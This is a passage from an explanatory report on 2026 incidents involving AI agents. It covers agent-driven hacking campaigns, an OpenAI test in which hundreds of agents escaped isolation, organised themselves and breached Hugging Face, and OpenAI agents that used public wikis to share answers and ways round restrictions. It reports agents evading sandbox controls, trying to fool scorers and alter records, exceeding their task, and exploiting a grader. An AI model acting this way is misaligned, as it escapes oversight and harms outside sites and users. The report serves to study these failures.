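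Coordination between attacks is much harder to find. Like Anthropic's internal agents, the agents in these campaigns worked in many small, separate swarms. GTG-1002's software kept a separate context for each target. The Cairn hacker ran each attack as a separate project, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that agents attacking one shop learned from the attack on another. Cancelling half the projects would probably not have affected the rest.

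An operator can enlarge a fleet by paying for more agents, but if the agents don't share what they learn, later attacks are no better than earlier ones. Agents that pooled what they learned could make later attacks cheaper and more successful. The shared pool of API keys is a partial exception, since a key stolen from one target helped pay for attacks on others. But the agents were sharing a resource rather than what they had learned, and they were following the operators' plan.

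Hacking agents do better than the persona accounts on several of the other tests. The Cairn agents worked for many hours from one short set of instructions, which is little human involvement. All four campaigns reached systems at many separate organisations.

The agents could also adapt during an attack. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) describes an intruder that took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes on one of Amazon's decoy servers. It tried five ways of removing the fake data, changing its method after each failure. Amazon is only moderately confident that the intruder was an autonomous agent, and the intruder appears to have worked alone.

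Lasting memory was more useful to these campaigns than a lasting identity. Claude kept files on each of GTG-1002's targets, which let it resume work after several days and let one operator hand over to another. Anthropic found signs that the group later passed its access to other teams. A hacking agent has little use for a stable public identity, because victims can block it more easily if they recognise its name.

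### The other events of "Black October"

Commentators began calling the month "Black October" because so many serious security problems became public at once. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, lists the Cairn and ARTEX campaigns alongside several events in which AI had a different role or may have had none.

The most serious case involved PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of the websites whose server language is known. Several security researchers had used AI to develop a way to exploit flaws in it. PHP's maintainers announced an emergency update on 20 October and released it the next day. The US National Security Agency urged website owners to install it immediately or take their sites offline. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, then detected millions of attempts to exploit the flaws.

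None of this shows a swarm. Researchers used AI to find a weakness, but the attempts that followed could have come from simple scripts, because an attacker who knows about a flaw can send the same request to millions of sites. Anthropic's Claude apparently also helped defenders find many of the more than 1,400 flaws addressed in Microsoft's largest-ever software update.

There was also much speculation that attackers had used AI against refrigeration systems in French supermarkets, but no public confirmation. The security company Claroty found that AI could help it develop working attacks on the same systems in 28 minutes for about $6, which shows that the explanation is possible but does not confirm it.

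The attack on OpenCode, a programming service, is a more plausible case of hacking by agents. Its co-founder, Dax Raad, described a non-stop attack by an autonomous model. According to Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, the company said the attackers had reached the accounts of 1.4% of its users, some of whom lost as much as $1,700. But Mint, an Indian newspaper that carried a *Wall Street Journal* report on the attacks, says it isn't clear which tools the hackers used on one of the victims.

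### What agents have and have not changed

Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at the security company CrowdStrike, told the *Journal* that there had been an "explosion of these agentic adversaries", some advanced and others very unsophisticated. Their methods, however, are largely familiar. Microsoft says ARTEX introduces no new attack techniques, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). GTG-1002 also relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available tools.

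Attackers can now try those methods more quickly and cheaply. In one case that Microsoft describes, an agent took five minutes to go from searching public code for exposed credentials to taking data from a company's cloud storage for secrets. Defenders can still use most of the measures that worked before, such as fixing known flaws and keeping credentials out of public view, but they have much less time to do so.

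Speed also makes the agents conspicuous. ARTEX does not hide its activity by default, and its bursts of rapid, varied requests stand out in a system's records. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says such tools "trade stealth for speed", though it warns that future ones may not. The operators were also careless. The open Cairn panels displayed controls for stopping attacks and sending agents to different targets, though Fagerland's team did not test whether a stranger could have used them.

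As with persona accounts, the known cases are therefore a biased sample, here weighted towards noisy or badly protected campaigns.

### Open-weight models and the spread of these tools

Anthropic could act against GTG-1002 because every request went through its own service. It banned accounts as it identified them during a ten-day investigation. ARTEX can run on almost any model, including open-weight models and versions altered to remove their safeguards. Microsoft points out in Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026) that no single company can therefore limit ARTEX's use through its own controls or see all of that use in its own records.

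Supervision by the leading AI companies therefore delays attackers only until open-weight models catch up with those companies' best products. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Forlini that attackers can already use open models of similar capability, which cost less but may be harder to set up.

The campaigns indicate only roughly how far open models lag behind closed ones. GTG-1002 relied on Claude in September 2025. A year later, the Cairn hacker appeared to be using both Claude Code and models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases open weights. If DeepSeek's models did much of the work, open models took no more than about a year to reach this level. But Fagerland's published findings don't show how the work was divided, and Claude Code can also run on other companies' models.

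Sophos, a security company, watched a Russian-speaking ransomware group called Aurora move during 2026 from models such as Anthropic's to open ones such as Kimi. The move freed Aurora from the model maker's supervision, but the group still reached its models through a $200-a-month subscription to Cursor, a commercial programming service that could close its account.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that open models could lead to widespread and devastating cyberattacks and said that governments may need to restrict them. Others believe open models help defenders more. When agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, a closed model refused to help with the defence, so the company turned to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Both arguments can be right, because a safeguard that can't tell attackers from defenders hinders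 anyone using a model that has it.

The attack software is as hard to withdraw as an open model. ARTEX's developer removed the code in October, but other developers had already copied it. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft* reports that the security company Censys counted 1,465 machines with exposed ARTEX control panels. In late November, another company, Infrawatch, reported more than 130 variants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026).

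By then, Microsoft had seen six groups using ARTEX, including Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group that earlier broke into at least eight US telecommunications companies. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* also links the tool to an attack that made the European Commission shut down two internal applications. It says that unidentified attackers apparently also used ARTEX against three US intelligence agencies.

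## The Hugging Face attack and agents that organised themselves

People started each of the hacking campaigns above and decided what kind of target the agents would attack. In July 2026, about 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked for the attack, and OpenAI, which was testing the agents, had tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another. The agents found a way to exchange messages, divided up the work and made rules for sharing resources without an assigned leader.

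*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the agents organised themselves. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety. OpenAI let them examine its records and published its own report on the same day as theirs, 26 August.

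### A test that many agents could not pass

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent has to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve this way. They included these tasks unintentionally, because it can be hard to tell whether a flaw is usable.

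OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and gave some of them enough computing power to run for days. It wanted to measure their full ability, so it turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public.

Agents with impossible tasks had the most reason to look for help. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, yet these 198 made up 93% of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be mentioned as one that a model had solved before. The agents rarely gave up, and those with larger budgets were more likely to find the other agents and join in.

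Unlike Moltbook's agents, these agents shared a goal, which was to find another way to pass that would work on any task. They also understood one another easily, even when a message looked too short to follow, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models doing similar work. In pursuing their goal, they got past the controls meant to isolate them, and many looked for ways to mislead the scorer or alter the records of what they had done.

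### Six days in July

All the agents could download software packages from one shared service, and they discovered that they could also leave text there for others to read. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task used the service to ask for ideas. It called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, and its request started what became the main message board.

| Date | What happened |
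|---|---|
| 8 July | PHASEONE10841 asks for help. Within three hours, 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages. |
| 9 July | An agent with the same task and a larger budget takes over the research and begins assigning work. |
| 10 July | OpenAI launches more agents. One agent finds exposed Hugging Face login details and shares them. |
| 11 July | An agent obtains data from a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of others switch to the attack. By the afternoon, it accounts for about 60% of messages and files. |
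| 12 July | At about 1:30 a.m. UTC, a large share of the agents stop at once. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents. |

By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. If the "tens of thousands" of agents in the test means at least 20,000, no more than 6% of them used the board.

Wijk and colleagues sorted most of the messages by type. Excluding files, about 53% of the sorted messages shared information or ideas, and 27% were questions or requests. Only about 5% were explicit coordination, such as claiming a task or telling others to stop. The true share of coordination was probably higher, because agents also assigned tasks in ordinary replies, but they seem to have used the board mainly to pool findings.

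More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined the attack once it began, some perhaps only briefly. Few seem to have needed an order to join. Wijk and colleagues had a language model label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could be given several. The model labelled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and only 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour.

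The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The effort was unnecessary, because most of the agents already had the right answer by an unintended route and OpenAI's version of ExploitGym didn't check how they got it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would check. Many copies of one model shared this mistaken belief, so adding more agents mostly increased the effort spent acting on it.

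### How one agent became a coordinator

The agent that took over the research arrived about ten hours after the first message. Wijk and colleagues call it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted the rest of its name. PHASEONE10841 saw that the new agent had the same task and far more budget left, and sent it a file of notes, so the new agent could start from PHASEONE10841's findings.

The investigators could read the reasoning that these models write out as they work. PHASEONE[big] wrote that it should find a way to delegate and "not own everything", and noted that too many agents were duplicating each other's work. It then sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. In a typical one, it told the agent which part of a problem to take, which parts others already had, and where to report.

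While it was active, PHASEONE[big] sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share peaked at about 20% on 9 July and fell to about 5% by 11 July, so other agents gave most of the assignments throughout.

Those figures understate its influence, because agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had at some point received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. With so small a sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. For one line of research, PHASEONE[big] appointed a series of owners and told them to recruit agents whose budgets were nearly used up. This created a hierarchy of at least three levels that no developer had designed.

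PHASEONE[big] could not pay the other agents or shut them down. But it had good notes and enough budget to keep a project going after others had stopped, which probably made its requests worth following. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate in some settings, so they may have treated a message from another agent much like an instruction.

A different agent, JAN183411, led the attack on Hugging Face. It was the first to run commands on the company's servers and quickly became a main coordinator. JAN183411 and another agent, LILY, assigned others to separate "lanes" of the work. PHASEONE[big] also sent some assignments, but seemed to lose interest when the agents it had sent to look for a link with the test found none. In the products described earlier, one agent orchestrates the whole job, whereas here the role passed to whichever agent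 had the most useful results, and the group changed direction within hours.

### Rules for shared resources

Hundreds of agents were using the same tools and files, so they risked undoing each other's work. Sumner had to step in with a rule for the agents in the Bun port, but the July agents developed their own rules. An agent could declare itself the owner of a resource, post HOLD to ask others to leave it alone, or post VETO to block a proposal.

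In one case, a file that a team depended on disappeared, and the agent that owned it didn't respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated, because only the owner was supposed to write to that location. It looked for a precedent and found that a third agent in a similar situation had waited a while before stepping in. It announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. The owner later returned, thanked the agent and agreed not to write to the location itself.

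An agent could also veto a proposal on ethical grounds. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to request access and asked the board for consent. Another objected that this would be social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea.

Other conventions spread by imitation. An agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but it never received any messages. About five hours later, a second agent created its own mailbox, apparently independently, because the main list of messages had grown too long. This one did receive messages, and another agent that came across a later mailbox copied its design.

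On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign messages cryptographically, which let readers check that two messages came from the same author. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Why some agents risked their own tasks

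Several of the group's projects needed experiments that could crash an agent's computer or ruin its chance of passing, and agents volunteered for them. Many believed the scorer would disqualify them for having already seen the answer, and others had little budget left, so they had little to lose. One agent that still had a very large budget reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and called the sacrifice rational.

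An agent with little to lose risks little by experimenting, but that doesn't explain why it would want to help the others. The agents' written reasoning gives some clues. They often referred to the others as peers or a "collective" and described sharing a discovery as altruistic, and they seldom tried to benefit from the board without contributing. But the label for helping peers applied to only 21 of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, so helping was probably a secondary motive for most.

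Some agents also came under pressure. One promised to run an experiment and then tried to postpone it by two hours. A recruiter told the agent that it had nothing to lose, that the result could save hundreds of others, and that it should keep its promise. The agent wrote that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but fairness required it to go ahead.

But the agent that first proposed one of these experiments did not run it. It prepared the experiment, estimated that running it was more likely to spoil its own result than to teach the others anything new, and removed the setup minutes before finishing its task.

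### Where coordination broke down

The rules worked only when agents saw them in time and chose to follow them. One agent posted a risky plan and invited vetoes, but waited only about 40 seconds before taking silence as consent. Another found that someone had changed its files despite a HOLD and wondered in its reasoning whether whoever did it was careless or malicious. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent's programs were blocking a shared queue and that the agent had ignored requests to pause them.

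Agents could also talk each other out of sensible doubts. One agent stopped before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because those systems were outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued.

Some failures came from overconfidence. The agents' virtual computers occasionally reset to an earlier state, and several agents tried to work out when this would happen. One theory was that a shortage of memory caused the resets, until other agents reported resets without any shortage. Another agent claimed to have found a pattern from very little data and told a team to prepare for the next wave at a particular time, but the wave didn't come and other agents soon rejected the theory. When one agent tried to cause a reset on purpose, it never reported back, and within about ten minutes the others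 were warning everyone not to repeat it.

Such warnings saved other agents from repeating a serious mistake, and an agent working alone could not have received them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Their best evidence is that some experiments ended the run of the agent that tried them, so only another agent could learn the result. But the group never achieved its main aim during the period studied, and the researchers found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

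### Why the activity fell

At about 1:30 a.m. on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. They belonged to two batches that had started at different times, and they hadn't mentioned a shared deadline in their messages. Wijk and colleagues therefore think some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know what it was. The shutdown doesn't seem to have been a response to the attack on Hugging Face, since OpenAI didn't link its agents to the attack until 20 July.

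The attack's eleven most important coordinators were all gone by early that morning. The attack had also produced little that the agents could use on their tests, so those that remained had less reason to continue. Activity was already much lower when Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July. Some of the remaining agents mistook the cut-off for a fault and decided to wait for the service to recover.

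The board survived, and a later set of agents found it after 13 July and adopted the signing scheme from the messages left there. Agents also broke into more of OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, when a security alert led the company to investigate. Agents can therefore learn a group's methods from shared text without any contact with its founders, but somebody still has to start the new agents.

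### How far to trust the account

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what one agent wrote and did, and about 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files. To check how complete these records were, they picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and found the likely author of 99. They estimate that they had slightly over 90% of the relevant activity, up from about 30% on their second visit.

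This was far too much to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, classify messages and write summaries, and checked samples by hand. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that it may have made the agents' reasoning look too innocent or their coordination too impressive. Some of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that the model misled them.

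The approximate number of messages is fairly reliable because it comes from the board's own records. The 10% share of assignments is less reliable because it combines two ways of deciding what counts as an assignment. The percentages for motives are the least reliable because the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. It allowed them to quote only thirty passages of reasoning directly, so they paraphrased the others, and it withheld some numbers to protect its intellectual property. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. They acknowledge that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies and that this affected some of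 their decisions about the text.

### Whether the agents went "rogue"

Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, says the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do", according to ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026). He argues that they communicated because OpenAI had rewarded them for it, and calls the security extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, blames negligence rather than a super-capable AI going rogue. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

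OpenAI puts more weight on what the agents did as a group. It calls the attack the first known case of an "automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization" and expects criminals to build such collectives deliberately.

OpenAI's evidence supports much of what Misra says about training. The company trains its models to hand work to a small number of other agents through an official tool. It believes the models generalised from this and began to look for other agents even without the tool. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note on the shared service asking for a missing file, and other agents soon found similar notes and added their own. Training then reinforced the habit, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply over one training run that contributed to the research model.

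There is also strong evidence of poor security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. An internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents' traffic caused an outage, OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

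OpenAI also had software that checks models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they had ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. That suggests the behaviour depended heavily on the setup, but an operator who wants an attack can leave those instructions out.

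Training and lax security explain why the agents looked for each other and why nobody stopped them, but they explain less about how the agents then organised themselves. OpenAI describes training its models to work with a few helpers on one task, whereas these agents numbered more than a thousand and had many different tasks. Their training data probably included descriptions of mailboxes, signatures and vetoes, but nobody had told the agents to use them or which agent should lead.

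Misra's wording also omits that each agent was told to use only the flaw named in its task. An agent can follow habits that training rewarded and still break its instructions. Agents often wrote that they were acting outside their task, and a few refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

The agents were therefore "rogue" in the sense that they did something nobody had authorised, but as far as the records show, they were trying to pass a test that people had set, not pursuing an agenda of their own. It is still uncertain how much of their teamwork came from multi-agent training. Giving the same tasks to a similar model without that training would help to settle this, but Wijk and colleagues were not asked to investigate how the behaviour arose.

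### What OpenAI supplied

The July agents organised themselves, but they did so with resources that OpenAI had already provided.

| Resource | How the July agents got it | What a swarm elsewhere would need |
|---|---|---|
| A capable model | OpenAI ran its research model with safeguards off | An open-weight model, or a provider that doesn't close its account |
| Computing power | OpenAI gave some agents budgets for several days | A way to pay for hardware or take it from others |
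| Many agents with one goal | OpenAI launched tens of thousands on similar tasks | A way to start copies or recruit other people's agents |
| A place to exchange messages | All the agents could reach one shared service | A site that every agent can use and whose owner doesn't clear it |
| Time to work | OpenAI's monitors were not running on the test | Hosts and victims that are slow to notice |

A public website could serve as the meeting place, as a wiki did for OpenAI's agents in a separate incident. Computing power would be much harder to replace. Neither OpenAI nor the investigators published what the July agents cost to run, but analysing their records used $400,000 in credits, about 80 times the estimated token bill for the whole Cairn campaign.

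The agents did obtain a few resources for themselves. They used login details that strangers had exposed, another person's online storage account, and someone else's rented computing environment. These helped them store files and reach other sites, but neither report describes an agent running its model outside OpenAI's systems.

These agents met the coordination test more fully than any other case so far, and they changed plans when an approach failed. They had less human direction than the Cairn agents, since no person chose Hugging Face as a target. Their names and notes lasted for days, and they acted on several outside services. But they lacked self-support. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs once it investigated, and by 25 July it had shut down all use of the research model.

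## The German wiki and other sites agents used to communicate

The agents in the July attack exchanged messages inside OpenAI's own systems. In May and June 2026, another group of OpenAI's agents communicated in much the same way on DseWiki, a public German-language wiki for programmers. Anyone can edit its pages, as on Wikipedia. The agents made roughly 17,000 edits, compared with about 20 edits to the wiki in the previous decade.

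Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published a report on the episode on 4 September. Von Arx runs Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit. The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, so they knew only what the agents had posted. By contrast, the investigators of the July attack could read the agents' private reasoning, but only within limits that OpenAI set.

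### A timed research task

Each agent had to look up US statistics on the web in several timed rounds. The German news agency dpa-AFX reports in *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki* that the time allowed fell sharply from the second round onwards. Some agents got questions that others had already answered, and an agent that found the answer on the wiki could respond almost instantly, as TechSpot points out. OpenAI had allowed the agents to read the web but not post on it, but they found a way round that limit.

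The task didn't mention other agents, according to *Agents coordinating without being told to*, an analysis of the report by the company noze. Each agent ran for less than an hour and kept no memory afterwards. Von Arx and colleagues don't know whether OpenAI was training or testing the agents.

The agents' questions concerned subjects such as construction wages and cancer rates, which fits a research task much better than a test of hacking ability, although Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) describes the task as probably a hacking test. This matters because OpenAI had told the July agents to attack software, so their attack could be explained as following instructions too eagerly, but the wiki agents had no such instruction. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, told Reuters that rogue behaviour may therefore not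 be confined to security tests.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents make test edits on a different wiki. |
| 24 May | Agents start posting on DseWiki. |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and begins removing them. |
| 16 June | Activity jumps, with about 13,000 edits over the next week. |
| 21 June | Visitors from OpenAI's own network appear on the site. |
| 22 June | The edits stop. |
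| 1–2 July | A last flurry of edits appears, on a different topic. |
| Late August | Von Arx and colleagues discover the activity. |

At the June peak, the agents made more than one edit a minute on average, day and night.

Press reports give three different totals for the agents' edits. The Reuters report *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter, gives more than 15,000 on DseWiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives roughly 17,000 for DseWiki and 18,000 for all the sites in the researchers' report, which also include Uncyclopedia and Texteditors.org. The Reuters figure is a lower bound, so it is consistent with the 17,000. The German report and Ars Technica attribute all 18,000 to DseWiki, which slightly overstates its share. Even the highest total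 may be too low, because DseWiki doesn't keep very short edits.

The posts appeared under more than 3,700 names, an average of about five posts per name. The number of agents may be different, since one agent could have used several names and several agents could have shared one.

### Notes that outlasted their authors

In many posts, agents asked for help with a particular question. One agent, working on employment figures, listed the four states it had been asked about so far and asked any agent further along the same sequence to add the next states. An agent that read the reply could look up the next figure before the question arrived. Unlike most comments on Moltbook, these posts gave other agents information they could use and a reason to answer.

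Some agents left advice for later agents. One warned that a session would probably end as soon as an agent gave its fifth answer, so the agent should post its result on the wiki before that answer. Another set up a public counter to measure how long sessions lasted, then posted a correction because its first measurement had started late. Agents also shared ways around their restrictions. In one case, 14 minutes after an agent posted a method, a second agent reported that it worked.

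The wiki served as memory for these agents, as memory files do for an OpenClaw assistant. A new agent could read what earlier ones had learned, add to it and disappear, and the next could continue from there. But the agents couldn't control this memory, since anyone could add a false answer and the moderator could delete the pages. When agents noticed the deletions, they made backup copies and told others where to find them. According to the German report, they also wrote new posts faster than the moderator could remove old ones, and some posed as one of the site's administrators.

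The posts don't show how much any of this improved the agents' scores or how so many agents found the same obscure site. Willison (2026) suggests in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that the agents were in training and that training rewarded those that used the wiki, so later versions already knew where to go. noze compares the site to a focal point, an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two strangers who must meet in a city but can't talk will each go where they expect the other to go. Copies of one model are likely to choose the same place because they learned from the same text.

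Both explanations could be right, since training could have strengthened a choice the first agents made independently. OpenAI found that training had reinforced the habit of leaving notes before the July attack, which makes Willison's suggestion more plausible. The jump in June also fits his suggestion, but OpenAI may have started more agents that week. OpenAI's training records could probably settle the question.

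A Google DeepMind experiment shows how quickly a shared memory can spread a way to cheat. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes how the company gave 100 agents a forum, private messages and a library of accepted solutions, then set them 71 mathematical problems and told them not to cheat. The agents correctly solved 37 in the first 57 minutes. One agent then found a flaw in the automatic grader, and within another 27 minutes the group had exploited it to get the other 34 accepted.

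Only 14% of the agents cheated, including some that had hesitated at first. 24% refused and protested, and 62% did not know what was happening. The protests failed because the agents could not remove false solutions and nobody was watching the channel for complaints. As a result, a few cheating agents were enough to fill the shared library with false solutions.

The agents on DseWiki only half meet the first of the six tests, because the group's memory lasted but its individual members did not. They coordinated mainly by pooling answers, and the posts quoted in press coverage show little of the division of labour seen in July. They adapted when the moderator intervened, and nobody had told them to cooperate. Their reach was narrower than their list of sites suggests, because about 94% of the posts were on one wiki. They could not support themselves, since OpenAI had started every agent and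 set its task.

### Tracing the agents to OpenAI

The names were the weakest evidence of a link to OpenAI, because anyone can choose a name. About half of them, such as "OpenAIResearcher", suggested a link. About 98.5% of the DseWiki edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, but many other companies use it too.

Someone on OpenAI's network in San Francisco browsed the wiki on 21 June, apparently by hand, and the edits stopped the next day. On 26 June, 33 addresses linked to OpenAI visited the site. Von Arx and colleagues conclude that the company had probably found the agents and stopped them. But a test that happened to end on 22 June would look much the same from outside, and the edits on 1 and 2 July suggest that the company had not fully fixed the problem.

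OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that the agents were its own. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company did not say what it had known or when. Reuters' sources said OpenAI officials had known about the episode for weeks, and that staff who wanted a wider investigation met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It also rejected Olejnik's view that the agents' attempts to tamper with the wiki amounted to attempted hacking.

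OpenAI said it had stayed silent because it had historically treated misalignment, in which a model doesn't follow its developers' intentions, as a subject for research papers. It said the July attack had gone through its security procedures because it affected the security of two companies. This explains which department handled the wiki episode, but not why OpenAI left the site's owner to clean up without an explanation.

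Financial Express' *OpenAI pauses AI model training second time in 3 months* reports that on 25 September OpenAI disclosed it had contacted dozens of organisations whose websites its agents may have used inappropriately. Some agents had used login details that strangers had left exposed. Others had posted spam or other material on outside sites, including public wikis, and the owners had to remove it. In at least 53 cases, an agent had uploaded a ChatGPT user's image to an image-hosting site. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data, but not to have their images uploaded to other sites.

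In another case, an agent copied public information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission onto an unrelated web page. Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) says this went beyond the agent's instructions. These cases confirm that OpenAI's agents wrote on a range of public sites. They are weaker evidence that the agents communicated, because a post is communication only if another agent reads it.

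### What volunteers found elsewhere

Within hours of the report on DseWiki, volunteers began finding similar posts on other sites. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and had it search for the same odd names and phrases. According to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), a group he belongs to, Swarmchasers, had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites by 10 September, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class.

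The counts vary because each investigator used different methods. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reviewed six sets of findings for Reuters. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 previously unreported sites, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Everyone Reuters spoke to agreed there were more than ten, but Reuters could not check every claim. Most investigators identified the same core of wikis, text storage sites and two universities' link shorteners.

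Reuters attributes the activity to OpenAI's agents, but Axios says that most of the new sites had not been traced to any company. The evidence is stronger for some sites than others. A long string of text appeared on DseWiki and another site at about the same time, which is hard to explain by chance. A similar username or a question on the same obscure subject is much less convincing. Most of the finds are only a handful of posts, which leaves little to compare.

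Some of the posts may also be fake, since anyone could have copied the agents' names and style onto an open wiki after 4 September, as a joke or to embarrass OpenAI. Posts that a site's own records date to May, June or July are much harder to fake. A screenshot without those records is poor evidence, as the invented Moltbook posts showed. OpenAI's admission that its agents had posted on public wikis makes the volunteers' findings more believable overall, but it doesn't confirm that agents used any particular site.

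### The AI Security Institute's July tests

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agents had the same research task and never posted, so the 18,000 posts don't show how common the behaviour was. The UK's AI Security Institute could measure this in its own tests because it knew how many it had run. In July 2026, it found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8% of runs.

The cases involved a shared public repository for storing and exchanging code, and pressure on a real maintainer of a software project. A repository that several agents can write to could serve as a message board, as DseWiki did. The maintainer was not part of the test and had not agreed to be affected by it.

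According to OpenAI, whose models were involved, the institute gave the agents internet access so that they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would. Like OpenAI in its own July tests, it also turned off the safeguards against hacking. The 8% is therefore a poor guide to how often agents do such things in ordinary use, and is more relevant to an operator who removes the safeguards on purpose.

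### Three months on a public page

The agents' messages were publicly readable from 24 May, but outside researchers found them only in late August, two months after the main activity had ended. The wiki's moderator noticed the posts within about nine days and treated them as spam, which was reasonable for someone looking at piles of links on an old website. Recognising them as agents' messages required knowing that agents might use a wiki this way.

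News of the July attack prompted Von Arx and colleagues to look for other agents on the internet. They asked Moonshot's Kimi K3 what kinds of sites might be ones where agents could write, then checked its suggestions. The agents they found were fairly easy to recognise once someone was looking, since they wrote thousands of posts, reused phrases and often used names that included "OpenAI". A smaller group that wrote less, on a site with many human users, could be much harder to notice.

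Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, said in September that OpenAI had not contacted him. An OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal for health statistics in June, but the company didn't tell the government until 10 September, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США*. OpenAI said it had found no sign of access to patient records.

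Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when the *Los Angeles Times* published its report. Transluce also found unwanted activity on other federal and state government sites, but could not clearly link all of it to OpenAI.

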